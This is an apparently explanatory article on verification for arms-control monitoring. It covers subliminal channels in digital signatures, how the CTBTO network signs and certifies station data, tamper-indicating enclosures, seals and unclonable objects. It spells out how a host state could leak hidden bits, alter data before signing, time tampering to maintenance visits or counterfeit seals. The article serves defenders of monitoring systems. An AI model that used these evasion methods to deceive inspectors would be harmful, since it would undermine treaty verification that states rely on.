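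Suppose the record's hash is 4 and a valid signature is any number whose cube leaves 4 when divided by 33. Only 16 qualifies among the numbers from 0 to 32. If the rule used squares instead of cubes, 2, 13, 20 and 31 would all qualify, and the signer's choice among them could carry two hidden bits. RSA uses an exponent that behaves like the cube. It has to be used with fixed padding, because some versions of RSA mix a random string into each signature, which again lets the signer choose among several valid signatures.

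The host also has to know that the public key is properly formed, because the inspector might otherwise supply one that works like the square. The station can show this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the host without revealing the secret numbers behind the key. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, includes such a proof in a related system and notes that the host needs it only once. A public key can itself contain a hidden message, but only a limited one because the key stays the same.

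For a sensor that signs by itself all day, unique signatures seem the best available remedy. Their main drawback for the inspector is lower efficiency. An RSA signature is about six times as long as an elliptic-curve one of similar strength and takes more computing to produce, which matters for small sensors like Sandia's. The inspector also has fewer algorithms to choose from, since any replacement must also produce unique signatures.

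### Why a fixed rule is not enough

Some modern versions of DSA and related schemes generate signatures deterministically. The device computes *k* by hashing the private key together with the record, so signing the same record twice gives the same signature. This protects against faulty random number generators, but it doesn't reassure a host that lacks the private key.

In the ElGamal example, suppose the inspector promises that the station derives its secret number by a fixed rule. The host receives the signature (10, 17) but would also have accepted (20, 5), and it cannot tell which one the rule produces without the private key. Having the station sign 11 again would not settle the question, because a station that breaks the rule could return the same signature both times.

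The station also cannot solve the problem by revealing the secret number. If the host learned that it was 3, it could put 3, 10 and 17 into the signing equation and narrow the private key down to 7 or 18. It could then use the public key to determine that the answer is 7, and forge any record it liked. A unique signature avoids this problem because the host can rule out every alternative signature with the public key alone.

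### Choosing the random number together

If the inspector wants to keep a scheme that needs random numbers, the host can help choose each one. The station must not control the number, because it could then hide a message in it, and the host must not learn the number, because it could then work out the private key. Schneier describes a protocol by Simmons that meets both conditions and works with the small numbers used above.

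1. The station picks 3 and sends the host 5³ mod 23 = 10. This commits it to the 3.
2. The host picks 5 and sends it to the station.
3. The station multiplies the two and signs with 15 as its secret number, which gives the signature (19, 8) on the message 11.
4. The host computes 10⁵ mod 23, gets 19, and knows that the station used the agreed number.

An inspector who tries to read the hidden message now recovers 15 and cannot get back to the 3 without knowing the host's contribution. If the prime is large, the host cannot work out the station's contribution either.

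The only choice the protocol leaves the station is whether to stop. *Communicating Through Subliminal-Free Signatures* (Teşeleanu, 2021) describes how the station could use this choice to send hidden bits. To send a 1, it completes the exchange only if the first part of the signature is odd, and to send a 0, only if it is even. Half of its attempts would fail for each hidden bit, and an attempt to send ten bits at once would succeed about once in 1,024 tries. Desmedt argues that a deliberate halt is not truly subliminal because the host can see it. That is fair, but it creates a problem for an honest inspector because every ordinary breakdown during signing now looks like an attempt to leak information.

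The host can also try different contributions to the protocol until the signature carries a message of its own. Simmons called this the cuckoo's channel because the host puts its message in somebody else's signature, as a cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest. Each extra unit of computing power halves the risk that the host takes long enough to be noticed, so ten units give it a 99.9 percent chance of success in Teşeleanu's analysis. Simmons designed a longer exchange to prevent this. But Teşeleanu found that the host could leak messages both by stopping the protocol and by the cuckoo's method in two later schemes, which their designers had presented as free of subliminal channels.

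The main drawback for the inspector is that the station can no longer sign alone. It has to accept messages from the host for every signature, so the host can send hostile input into the enclosure or stop the signing by not replying. The two sides could reduce interruptions by agreeing on a batch of random numbers in advance, because these do not depend on the readings. The host still cannot prove to another country that a signature contains no hidden message, because it could have invented the record of the exchange.

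### Recomputing or resending the output

The host could rule out hidden choices by recomputing every output and comparing the results bit by bit. With a message authentication code, it can do so once the inspector releases the shared key, as in Simmons's 1972 compromise. With a deterministic signature, it would need the private key, so the inspector can allow recomputation only after storing all the records and retiring the key. The inspector then needs a steady supply of new keys, and the signatures lose much of their value as evidence because the host can forge old records once it has the key. The host also discovers a leak only after it has happened.

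In Desmedt's scheme, the host alters the messages as they leave the station. The station sends an opening number, which the host multiplies by a random number before passing it on. The inspector replies with random questions, the station answers them, and the host adjusts each answer to match its earlier change. The inspector can still verify that only the station could have answered, but the host's random factor has scrambled anything hidden in the original numbers. The host also randomises the questions, because the inspector could hide messages to the station in them.

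This gives the host strong protection, but the inspector's headquarters has to take part in several rounds of questions for each message. The proof also works only once, and it gives the inspector no evidence to show a third country.

This mathematics does not cover the physical signal. A transmitter could hide data by sending a message a few thousandths of a second early for a 0 and late for a 1, or by slightly varying the strength of its signal. The host can remove these variations by storing each message in a buffer and resending the same bits from its own transmitter on a fixed schedule. Recent proposals for AI data centres also re-time outputs. Resending does not remove a message hidden inside the signature, because changing a single bit would make the signature invalid. Hosts therefore need both resending and either a unique signature or jointly chosen randomness.

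When the host controls retransmission, the inspector receives data later and loses some control over what arrives. The Red Box that Benz and colleagues describe would even let the host redact monitoring data before passing them on, without casting doubt on the authenticity of the rest. The inspector would have to agree beforehand which fields the host may remove, because a host with something to hide would want to redact the reading that revealed it.

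Simmons (1998), in *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels*, asks whether a "subliminal-free" channel is a contradiction in terms. A device that can choose whether to send a message can always convey something by staying silent. The host and inspector can realistically aim to make the remaining capacity so small, and its use so visible, that leaking a useful secret would take longer than the secret stays valuable. The missile plan was vulnerable because ten bits were enough to leak a useful secret.

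## Managing keys across a monitoring network

The missile plan involved one host and one inspector, but a treaty with many members has many of both. The International Monitoring System will have stations in 89 countries when it is complete. The stations record ground motion, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Host states operate them, and all 187 states that have signed the test-ban treaty can receive the data. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna manages the network. At the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the planned 321 stations and 14 of the 16 supporting laboratories, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A certified station meets the network's technical specifications, including its rules for signing data. The network runs provisionally because the treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications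 required for it to enter into force, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*.

Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how an international monitoring organisation began to sign its data around 2000. The paper does not name the organisation, but its instruments, members and timetable fit the CTBTO. None of its member governments would let the organisation vouch for data on their behalf, so each had to be able to check the data itself.

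### Why the network uses signatures

Suppose the stations used message authentication codes instead. If all the states shared one key for each station, any of them could forge that station's data and blame the host. If each state had its own key for each station, the completed network would need 321 × 187 = 60,027 keys, and every record would need 187 tags. At 32 bytes per tag, that comes to 5,984 bytes. A basic seismic station records three channels (vertical, north–south and east–west) at 40 samples a second. At four bytes per sample, ten seconds of data take up

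3 × 40 × 10 × 4 = 4,800 bytes

before compression, so the tags would take up more space than the readings. Even then, a tag would be no evidence to another state.

Simmons's method of releasing each key late would avoid most of these tags. But each state would have to be sure it had received a record before the key became public, and a state that fetched the data a week later could not be sure of that. With a digital signature, each signing device needs only one key pair, and any state can check the signature at any time.

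Signatures take more computing than message authentication codes. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, a poster for the CTBTO's 2025 science conference, Mukhortova and Afonin timed both on a desktop computer and found that a code was faster than an elliptic-curve signature. They recommend codes for high-volume data and signatures for critical evidence. However, their advice was for the tablets that inspectors carry during a visit, which exchange data with their own organisation's server. Governments that distrust each other must all be able to trust the data from a permanent station, and a three-channel station needs only four signatures every ten seconds. The heavier load falls on the data centres that check signatures from the whole network. Crawford and Chadwick found this load significant in the early 2000s, but a modern desktop processor can check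 thousands of signatures a second.

### Where the station signs

Primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously, in frames that cover ten seconds or less for most channels. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, explain that the station signs each channel separately and, in the newer of two formats, then signs the whole frame. An analyst can therefore check one channel on its own, and the outer signature ties the channels to each other and to the frame's sequence number. After an outage, the station sends its newest frames first and the older ones later, so the receiver must use the sequence numbers to put them in order. Stations also buffer at least seven days of data, so a host that cuts the link for an afternoon only delays the record unless it also destroys the buffer.

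Auxiliary seismic stations e-mail data on request from Vienna and can include the signed channel in text form. Radionuclide stations, which collect radioactive material from the air, usually e-mail one or two spectra a day. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes how engineers added signatures to these messages using an ordinary secure e-mail standard.

*Seismic Data Acquisition System (SDAS) Component Evaluation* (Kromer, Harris and Townsend) lists the network's security rules as of 2002. Each station had to digitise and sign its data at the sensor site, inside an environment that detects tampering. A dedicated device had to compute the signatures, generate its own keys and never disclose the private key.

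Under these rules, the data is unsigned on two stretches of its path. It travels from the seismometer to the digitiser as a voltage, then from the digitiser to the signing device as numbers that anyone with access could change. In the equipment that Kromer and colleagues tested, the digitiser and the signing device were separate units from different manufacturers, so the connection between them needed physical protection. Merchant and Slad evaluated a newer digitiser that can authenticate its own output, which shortens the exposed path.

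Crawford and Chadwick report that signing data at the exact point of collection was impractical in some underground and underwater installations. Underwater microphones digitise sound beside the sensor and send it ashore through optical fibre. If a station signs the data only on shore, the signature cannot reveal tampering that happened anywhere along the cable.

Manually operated radionuclide stations are the most exposed to tampering before the data are signed. A pump draws at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour through a filter for a day. The filter may then wait up to another day before a detector measures it for at least 20 hours. An operator changes and prepares the filter by hand. A dishonest operator could replace it with a clean one, and the station would put a valid signature on the clean filter's spectrum.

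A signing device can also integrate its cryptographic hardware badly. Kromer and colleagues found that the tested device produced valid signatures using a cryptographic card certified to a US government standard, but they had not yet verified that the device used the card securely.

Switches on the vault, cabinet or building provide a partial check on the equipment that handles data before it is signed. If someone opens a door, a seismic station reports it in its data stream, and a radionuclide station sends a message. Staff in Vienna monitor these reports and compare each alarm with the published work schedule, because maintenance also triggers the switches. A host that wanted to alter equipment would therefore do best to act during a scheduled visit, when maintenance would explain the alarm. In the 2002 tests, the signing device reported the opening of its own enclosure, but the engineers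 did not yet have the hardware to test the vault alarm.

### Certifying a station's key

Before anyone can check a signature, they need to know that the public key belongs to the station. Otherwise a host could generate a key pair on a laptop, present the public key as the station's and sign invented data. The network prevents this with certificates. A certificate is a statement, signed by a body called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular station. Crawford and Chadwick, Sandia National Laboratories and Guralp Systems between them describe how a station gets one:

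1. A security token at the station generates the key pair. The private key stays in the token's hardware and never appears in the digitiser's files.
2. The station puts the public key into a certificate request and signs the request with the new private key, which shows that the requester holds it.
3. Observers at the station sign a message vouching for the public key and send it to the key management centre.
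4. A group of approvers checks the observers' signatures. If at least *m* of the *n* approvers agree, the certificate authority issues the certificate.
5. The authority puts the certificate in a directory, where Vienna and the national data centres can retrieve it.
6. The station starts signing with the new key, usually after the receiving centre has installed the certificate.

Some underground and underwater devices could not produce a standard request, so observers had to read out the bare public key and vouch for it themselves. Observers are also useful when the request is standard, because a signed request proves only that somebody holds the private key, not that the key is inside a token.

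The CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* describes a three-day course the organization held in April 2026 on generating keys and installing certificates. Public key infrastructure (PKI) is the system that issues and manages certificates. If the host's own staff carry out these steps, independent witnesses and tokens that prevent keys from being exported are even more important.

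For a given *n*, raising *m* makes it harder to certify a false key but easier to block a genuine one. Certifying a false key takes *m* dishonest approvers, and blocking a genuine one takes *n* − *m* + 1. With three approvals required out of five, either takes three people. If all five had to approve, certifying a false key would take all five, but any one of them could keep a station out of the system.

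The designers first considered enforcing this rule mathematically. In threshold cryptography, each party holds a share of the authority's private key, and a minimum number of parties must contribute to produce a signature. But researchers had found ways for participants to cheat in some of these schemes, and no practical version existed for DSA. Several governments preferred DSA because RSA can also encrypt, and they worried about exporting it. The designers instead enforced the rule through software and procedures. This was easier to build, but it protects less against insiders because the authority's server still holds a complete signing key. Someone who took over the server might be able to issue a certificate without any approvals.

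### Checks in Vienna and at national data centres

The International Data Centre in Vienna retrieves each station's certificate, checks the signatures and excludes data that fail the check from event detection. National data centres can run the same checks. Crawford and Chadwick point out that national centres can also keep their own record of failures, which makes it harder for anyone in Vienna to hide one. But a state needs equipment and trained staff to use its right to check, and states without a working centre have to rely on checks by others. CTBTO reports that 17 states have set up or revived national data centres since it launched a programme for this purpose in 2022.

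In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), Draelos warned that the Vienna centre could be a single point of failure and recommended that national centres provide a backup for storing and routing data. He also noted that the network's designers had not agreed on a threat model, which describes who might attack the network and how.

The CTBTO's published reliability figures measure how much data arrives, not how often signatures fail. Sid Ahmed's *Downtime Statistics and Failure Analysis of International Monitoring System* uses a measure called "Data Availability Unauthenticated", so its figures cannot be used to calculate how often equipment that nobody has tampered with produces a bad signature. Without that rate, an outsider cannot easily judge whether ten signature failures in a week at one station are suspicious.

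Better cryptography would do little to reduce the network's reported data losses. Seismic stations are supposed to deliver at least 98 percent of their data. Sid Ahmed found that about 73 percent of primary seismic stations had met this target since 2013, while more than 90 percent of infrasound stations, which record low-frequency sound in the air, met it in 2022. For primary seismic stations, the largest losses came from problems in the category "Host Country", which were few but lasted a long time because solving them often required long discussions. Equipment faults caused the second-largest losses. *Operation of International Monitoring System Network* (Nikolova, Araujo and colleagues, 2015) gives average availability in 2014 as 95.7 percent for primary seismic stations and 75.1 percent for stations that detect radioactive noble gases.

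### Commands from Vienna

The monitoring organisation in Vienna can command a station to calibrate its sensors, measure a detector's background radiation or change its keys. To check the signatures on these commands, the station needs its own list of the people authorised to send them, with their certificates. The signatures also protect the host state, which can use them to check that commands to equipment on its territory come from the agreed organisation.

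Crawford and Chadwick warn that a station may still obey an official whose authority Vienna has withdrawn if the station is offline or relying on an old list. The designers wanted to require several people to issue the same command, but they had not yet built this function in the early 2000s. They also planned to limit how many stations any one person could command. A host might cut a station's connection to keep it from learning about a withdrawal, but this would also stop the station's data from arriving.

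### Revoking and replacing keys

If a private key may have leaked, the certificate authority adds the station's certificate to a revocation list, which centres consult when they check signatures. The list records the dates when each certificate was valid, but these are of limited help because a thief can sign a record today and date it last year. Any record that first appears after the theft is therefore doubtful whatever its date, though records that Vienna received earlier are still good evidence. Someone could also misuse revocation by falsely reporting a leak, which would make a working station's data unusable until its operators installed a new key.

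In the system that Kromer and colleagues tested, changing a key without visiting the station took two commands. The first made the signing device generate a new key pair, and the second made it start using the new private key. Crawford and Chadwick describe a plan in which the station signs the request for a new certificate with its old key. The signature shows that the new key comes from the same device, as long as nobody has stolen the old one. A thief could use the old key to sign a request for their own key, so somebody has to go to the station after a suspected theft.

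The station also has to hold both the old and new keys while it waits for the new certificate. If it can store only one, it must start signing with the new key immediately, and nobody can authenticate its data until the certificate arrives.

Crawford and Chadwick give a minimum key lifetime of five years. If every certified station had one key and replaced it every five years, the network would need about 59 key changes a year. The real number would probably be higher, because a new seismic array has at least nine sensor sites and the 2002 rules required signing at each one. Users already found the procedures burdensome when only a quarter to a third of the stations were signing. Those who did not understand the system well tended to think the effort outweighed the benefit. This is also a security problem, because people who see no point in a check are more likely to skip it.

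### Comparing one station with the others

The comparison between stations, which can expose a staged reading, begins with software in Vienna. It picks out signals at each station and looks for groups that could have come from one source. It then adjusts the estimated location and time of the event until the predicted arrivals match the observed ones as closely as possible. For station *i*, the remaining error is

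*r*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ − (*t*₀ + *T*ᵢ),

where *t*ᵢ is the time the signal arrived, *t*₀ is the estimated time of the event and *T*ᵢ is the predicted travel time. A station with a false clock will show a similar error for one earthquake after another. If a host has replaced the readings with a recording of quiet ground, the station will miss earthquakes that its neighbours detect.

Several earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more occur around the world on an average day, providing a free check on station data. To pass this check, a false record would have to contain every earthquake the station should have detected, with the right timing and strength. The host would also have to work quickly, because 97 percent of the data from a continuous station must reach Vienna within five minutes. The easiest approach might be to remove only the explosion from the real readings.

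Auxiliary stations give a host more warning. Once the primary stations detect an event, the data centre in Vienna requests data from every auxiliary station within 30 degrees of it, or about 3,300 kilometres. The host can learn from the request which event is being examined. This warning is of little use if the station signs its data when it records them, but it could help a host tamper with the data if the station signs them only when it replies.

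Comparison works best for events that many stations in different countries can detect. A small explosion might appear clearly only at a few nearby stations, all belonging to the host. Other evidence can then help, since an underground test may also release radioactive gas that drifts across a border. For radionuclide samples, the network can ask one of its laboratories to measure the filter again. A second measurement can reveal a false spectrum, but not if the operator replaced the filter with a clean one and sent that same clean filter to the laboratory.

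### Algorithms that age faster than stations

The 2002 rules required DSA with a 1,024-bit public key and the hash function SHA-1. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI Amsterdam produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. This removed much of the safety margin, though it does not let a host forge seismic readings directly, because the attacker has to compose both files and the station composes its own records. Sandia had already listed elliptic-curve signatures and the newer SHA-2 hash functions, including SHA-256, by 2014. That list is now twelve years old, and equipment already in the field has to be updated separately when the rules change.

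Keys of a given length also become easier to break over time. In 2020 researchers used open-source software to factor an 829-bit number from the RSA challenge list, a set of test problems for code-breakers. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. The US standards institute NIST had already stopped accepting 1,024-bit RSA and DSA keys for new government signatures after 2013.

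The usual estimate of the work needed to factor a number *N* by the best conventional method is proportional to

exp[1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)].

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, or roughly half a million core-years. A national government could probably supply that much computing. A 1,024-bit DSA key depends on a different problem, but a closely related method solves it with somewhat more work. Much of that work is a one-time calculation for the public prime number. If many stations shared a prime, a host could do the calculation once and then break each station's key with fairly little extra work. Any station still using 1,024-bit DSA therefore needs a new key and a new algorithm. Elliptic-curve signatures are not vulnerable to this method. The best known conventional attack on a 256-bit curve takes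 about 2¹²⁸ steps.

A large quantum computer would break RSA, DSA and elliptic-curve signatures. In August 2024, NIST published two signature standards designed to resist such a computer, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and *PQC Standards Compliance for Government* lists a third, FN-DSA, as a draft. All three produce much longer signatures than the older schemes. Crawford and Chadwick's organisation reserved 40 bytes in each transmission frame for a DSA signature. A ten-second frame from a three-channel station contains four signatures and 4,800 bytes of uncompressed readings. The table shows how much space the four signatures would need under each scheme, using the smallest signature it offers.

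| Scheme | Bytes per signature | Bytes per frame |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, 1,024-bit | 40 | 160 |
| Elliptic curve, 256-bit | 64 | 256 |
| FN-DSA | 666 | 2,664 |
| ML-DSA | 2,420 | 9,680 |
| SLH-DSA | 7,856 | 31,424 |

With ML-DSA, the signatures would take up twice as much space as the readings. Signing only the whole frame would cut the signature data to 2,420 bytes per frame, but a user who wanted to authenticate one channel would then have to obtain all of them. Longer frames would also reduce the overhead, but they would delay the data slightly. All three schemes allow many valid signatures on the same record, which gives a host worried about hidden messages another reason for caution.

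Signatures can wait longer than encryption for the move to quantum-resistant algorithms. Someone can copy an encrypted secret today and read it once a quantum computer exists, but a forger who wants to deceive the CTBTO needs to break a station's key while the station is still using it. The move will be difficult, though, because station equipment lasts so long. Grobbelaar (2025), in *Building the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*, expects a large share of the stations to pass 20 years since certification within the next decade. The CTBTO worked on 62 major replacement projects at certified facilities in 2025 and completed 13. At that rate, an algorithm introduced only when stations are rebuilt would take more than 20 years to reach the whole network. The CTBTO also installs the latest version of its station software only on newly deployed computers, which makes testing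 easier but keeps older versions in use. New signing devices should therefore be able to accept another algorithm and have enough memory and bandwidth for longer signatures.

A forger who breaks an old key can create records dated to the years when the station used it. The CTBTO's archive in Vienna covers about 30 years, and a false record dated 2005 might carry a valid 2005 signature. It would not match the copies that national data centres stored at the time, if they kept them. The CTBTO could protect the archive further by hashing all the old records and signing the result with a newer algorithm before the old one can be broken.

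## Enclosures and seals that reveal tampering

A signature on sensor data can be trusted only if the housing protects both the private key and the sensor. If the host can open the signing device and copy the key, or reach the wire between the detector and the signing chip, a stronger algorithm gives no protection. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) note in *Anti-Tamper Radio* that mathematical attacks on good cryptography are now largely infeasible, so attackers look for weaker parts of the system.

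A housing can make entry leave a lasting trace or destroy the cryptographic key, but it cannot keep a government out indefinitely. Treaty equipment uses seals to protect openings such as lids and doors, and tamper-indicating enclosures to protect whole surfaces. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) explains that equipment needs both because a seal on a lid cannot show that somebody drilled through the side. An inspector therefore has to check the container, the wire that closes it and the seal.

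### What belongs inside the boundary

Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) recommends putting the sensor head, its electronics and the digitiser inside a tamper-indicating enclosure and signing the data there. Equipment further along the data path can then be ordinary commercial hardware. If the digitiser has to be elsewhere, the cable to it still needs metal conduit that inspectors check by eye, an approach Sandia marked "Need a better method".

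A small enclosure is easier to check. A 10 cm cube has 0.06 square metres of surface, while a cabinet 2 metres tall and 60 cm square has about 5.5. An inspector who searches a palm-sized area each minute for patched holes a millimetre wide would need six minutes for the cube and nine hours for the cabinet. Smartt and Gastelum add that inspectors may be unable to reach the back or underside of a large object.

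According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the camera system that the agency planned to introduce from 2012 holds all its sensitive parts and data in a sealed core module, so other parties can install or replace the remaining parts without compromising the data. It is harder to seal all the sensitive parts together in a large detector, or in one whose sensing element has to sit far from its electronics because of heat or radiation.

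### Enclosures that inspectors examine

A passive enclosure has no power supply and keeps the marks of an attack until somebody inspects it. Anodised aluminium is a common choice. Anodising grows a layer of aluminium oxide with a different texture from the metal below, so a cut exposes the metal, and an intruder would have to restore the layer to hide the cut. Other designs use brittle ceramic or glass that shatters, coatings that glow under ultraviolet light, or printed shrink wrap in several layers.

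These materials are cheap and can last for years, but they depend on the inspector noticing the damage. Heidi Smartt of Sandia told R&D World that examining anodised containers is slow and highly subjective, because inspectors can struggle to tell signs of tampering from scratches caused by ordinary wear. Such scratches are common in nuclear plants. *Development of tamper-indicating devices to support the modernization of nuclear inventory management* (2025) still describes existing methods for metal storage containers as dependent on manual inventory control and visual inspection.

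Instruments can make the examination less subjective. An eddy current reader induces small electric currents in a metal wall, and drilling, plugging or re-welding the wall changes how those currents flow. The method suits containers that belong to the host, because the host may not let the inspector coat or modify them. The IAEA has also used a laser system that maps cracks, pits and dents in a container's surface and compares the map with an earlier one.

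Inspectors also find a trace on the surface only at their next visit. If visits are six months apart and the host stole the key soon after the last one, the inspector has nearly six months of validly signed data that it can no longer trust. Schanfein, Denslow and Larimer (2018) argue in *Active Tamper Detection for Secure Enclosures* that passive enclosures may be acceptable in an organisation's own buildings but are more problematic for an agency that leaves equipment unattended in other people's.

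### Enclosures that erase the key

An active enclosure contains sensors that run continuously and a circuit that destroys the private key when one of them trips. The device can then no longer sign data, and headquarters can tell from the missing signatures that something has happened. If the device generated its own key and never released it, the host cannot restore the key.

Sandia's third-generation junction box shows how this works. The box copies readings from an operator's instrument and signs them for the inspector. A field trial of the previous version had taught the designers that the keys needed a tamper-indicating enclosure, and that the clock lost the time whenever the power failed. Hymel and Thomas (2016), in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*, list the changes:

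1. A dedicated cryptographic chip holds the private key in "anti-remanent" storage. Ordinary memory can keep a faint trace of a value it has held for a long time, and this storage is meant to prevent that.
2. Mechanical sensors detect opening of the case. With an added layer of foil, the designers rate the protection at level 4, the highest in the US government's FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic hardware.
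3. Another circuit monitors the supply voltage and the temperature. It trips below 2.1 or above 4.0 volts, and below −35 or above 95 °C.
4. If anything trips, an all-analogue circuit destroys the key in about 50 microseconds.
5. A battery keeps the clock running and preserves the key when the mains supply fails.

The voltage and temperature limits exist because chips can malfunction outside their normal range. Too high a voltage can cause errors, and too low a voltage may leave the circuit without enough energy to erase anything. Very cold memory can hold its contents for a while after it loses power. The designers presumably chose an analogue trigger because it does not rely on a processor, which might be busy, crashed or switched off.

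In 50 microseconds, a tool moving at one metre per second advances 0.05 mm, about half the thickness of a sheet of paper. The device takes around 5 milliseconds to sign a block of data, a hundred times as long, so it has no time to sign a last message reporting a break-in. If the box's regular signed state-of-health messages stop, the inspector has to treat this as a possible alarm, even though an ordinary breakdown would look the same.

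The battery stops a host from destroying the key with a power cut and calling it an accident, but the key survives only as long as the battery does. The IAEA's electronic seal, EOSS, therefore keeps its ordinary batteries, which last about two years, in an outer housing where inspectors can change them. An emergency battery in the inner housing lasts about ten years and guarantees that there is always enough power to erase the keys. A foil of very fine wires lines the whole inner housing to detect drilling.

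Staat and colleagues are stricter, and would treat even a temporary loss of power as a loss of integrity, because somebody could have altered the monitoring circuit while it was off. That is the safer rule for a bank's key store, but for a sensor in a remote plant with an unreliable power supply, it would mean sending an inspector after every outage that outlasted the battery.

Sandia's junction box was still a prototype in December 2016, and engineers there were testing how long it would last. Hymel and Thomas give no rate of accidental erasure, which matters as much as the speed of erasure. The host cannot look inside a working box without destroying its key, so the host's specialists have to examine the hardware before the key exists or take apart another unit.

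### Metal, fibre-optic and electronic seals

The most common IAEA seal is a metal cap about the size of a large coin. The inspector threads a wire through the lid or hasp and secures its ends inside the cap, whose two halves snap together. The agency adopted the design in 1966 from a seal used by the US tax service, and by 2011 it was checking about 20,000 of them a year. Before a seal goes out, technicians photograph the random scratches and smears of solder that each seal has on its inner surface. When the seal's service ends, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the inside with the photograph.

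| Seal | What identifies it | What reveals opening | Where the IAEA checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Scratches and solder smears inside | Damage to the cap or wire | Vienna, after removal |
| Fibre-optic loop (COBRA) | Random pattern of cut fibre ends | A change in the pattern of light | In place |
| Ultrasonic bolt | Random arrangement of metal discs | A pin that breaks on removal | In place, including under water |
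| Electronic (EOSS) | Secret keys in the seal | Interrupted light pulses | In place or remotely |

The electronic seal sends a pulse of light around a fibre loop about eight times a second and records the time of every opening and closing. This makes it reusable and lets an inspector see, for example, that a door opened at 14:05 on Tuesday, whereas a metal cap shows only that somebody got in since the last visit. The IAEA said in 2011 that there was no known way of splicing the fibre between pulses, but that statement is now fifteen years old. The agency restricts its adhesive seals to temporary uses of 24 hours or less.

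The IAEA is replacing the metal cap with the field verifiable passive seal. The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and needs no tools or batteries, according to the IAEA's *Small device, big effect*. An inspector can check it on site with a special reader, and so can discover a broken seal during the visit rather than after the trip home. The agency planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually retire the metal caps.

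Sandia has tried to make tampering obvious without a reading device. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a clear plastic disc filled with coloured beads, which contain a chemical that darkens in oxygen. When the researchers drilled into the shell, the beads turned black, usually within an hour or two. Of 83 seals assembled for testing, five (6 percent) gave false alarms. One turned black when it was removed from the oxygen-free workbench, and four did so when the researchers threaded the wire.

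Ageing was the larger problem. The wire passes through rubbery plugs that slowly let in air, and after three or four months at room temperature some seals had darkened enough to look tampered with. The researchers made 85 more in 17 variations, and every seal with plugs aged significantly. Seals without plugs didn't age, but they have no place for a wire. Until somebody finds a better plug, the design can't replace a metal cap that may hang on a container for a year or more.

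### Counterfeits and the reference record

An undamaged seal or enclosure is weak evidence on its own, because the host state can counterfeit it. A serial number doesn't help, because anyone can engrave the same number on a copy. According to White and colleagues, a seal or enclosure needs an identifying feature that an inspector can measure but nobody can reproduce.

Random features can reveal a counterfeit seal if the inspector has a record to compare them with. The inspector has to record the features before the host is alone with the device, and keep the record where the host cannot change it. If the inspector first photographs the seal on a return visit, the host may already have replaced it with a counterfeit, which will then match the photograph at later inspections.

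The comparison also needs some tolerance, because two measurements of the same object never agree exactly. If a reading device converts each seal's pattern into a list of numbers, the inspector needs to know how much two readings of the same seal usually differ, and how much readings of different seals differ. If these ranges are far apart, a threshold between them will separate genuine seals from copies. If wear and bad lighting make the ranges overlap, the inspector has to choose between rejecting some genuine seals and accepting some copies.

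The same approach can check the sensor inside the housing. Vavrek and colleagues (2025, *Science & Global Security*) describe a method for gamma-ray detectors. The inspector changes the detector's settings at random, records a spectrum at each one, and keeps the series as a baseline. After the host has had a chance to tamper with the detector, the inspector repeats the same sequence of settings and compares the two series statistically. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026), Li, Vavrek and Peisert extend the method to comparisons between different detectors. They found this harder because the baseline varies non-linearly with the settings and a simple threshold may not be enough. The inspector would have to map that variation on untampered units beforehand.

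### Objects that nobody can copy

A physically unclonable function is an object whose response to a measurement depends on random details of its structure, which even its maker cannot reproduce. The inspector sends an input, called a challenge, and checks the object's response against one recorded earlier. Some protective covers for circuit boards work this way. The device measures the capacitances in a fine mesh around the board and derives its key from the measurements, which change if the mesh is damaged.

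*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) tests a way to detect tampering in a whole room using radio waves. The test setup was a metal container holding steel drums, two radio antennas and 20 small motorized mirrors. Radio waves bounce off everything in the container, so the received signal depends on the angles of the mirrors and the position of every drum. The inspector visits once to install the apparatus, seal the room, and secretly record the responses to a random selection of mirror settings. Later, the inspector sends one of these settings from abroad, and the host has to return the matching response within a short agreed time. Queries are perhaps a minute apart, which leaves the host little time to tamper between them. The inspector uses each recorded setting only once, but can send settings with unrecorded responses in between,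 because the host cannot tell which answers the inspector can check.

Each of the 20 mirrors has 200 positions, which gives 200²⁰, or about 10⁴⁶, settings. Many are too similar to tell apart, because a mirror has to turn about 44 degrees to change the response reliably. That leaves about eight useful positions per mirror and 8²⁰, or roughly 10¹⁸, distinct settings. At 0.4 seconds each, recording them all would take the host about 15 billion years.

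Over four weeks, responses to the same setting stayed much closer together than responses to different ones. Moving a drum by about a millimetre pushed the response more than three standard deviations beyond the normal variation. If that variation follows a bell curve, about one response in 740 would exceed this threshold without any tampering, so an inspector who sent one recorded setting an hour among the others would get a false alarm about once a month. The inspector could test another setting before accusing anyone.

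The test's weak point is that a host could collect many responses and train a neural network to imitate the room. The researchers tried this with up to 1.28 million examples and could not fool the test when it used 16 or more mirrors. But they estimate that about 11 million examples would defeat a test with 20 mirrors, and the host could collect that many in eight weeks. A treaty lasts for years, so a real system would need more mirrors or some limit on how often the host can run the test.

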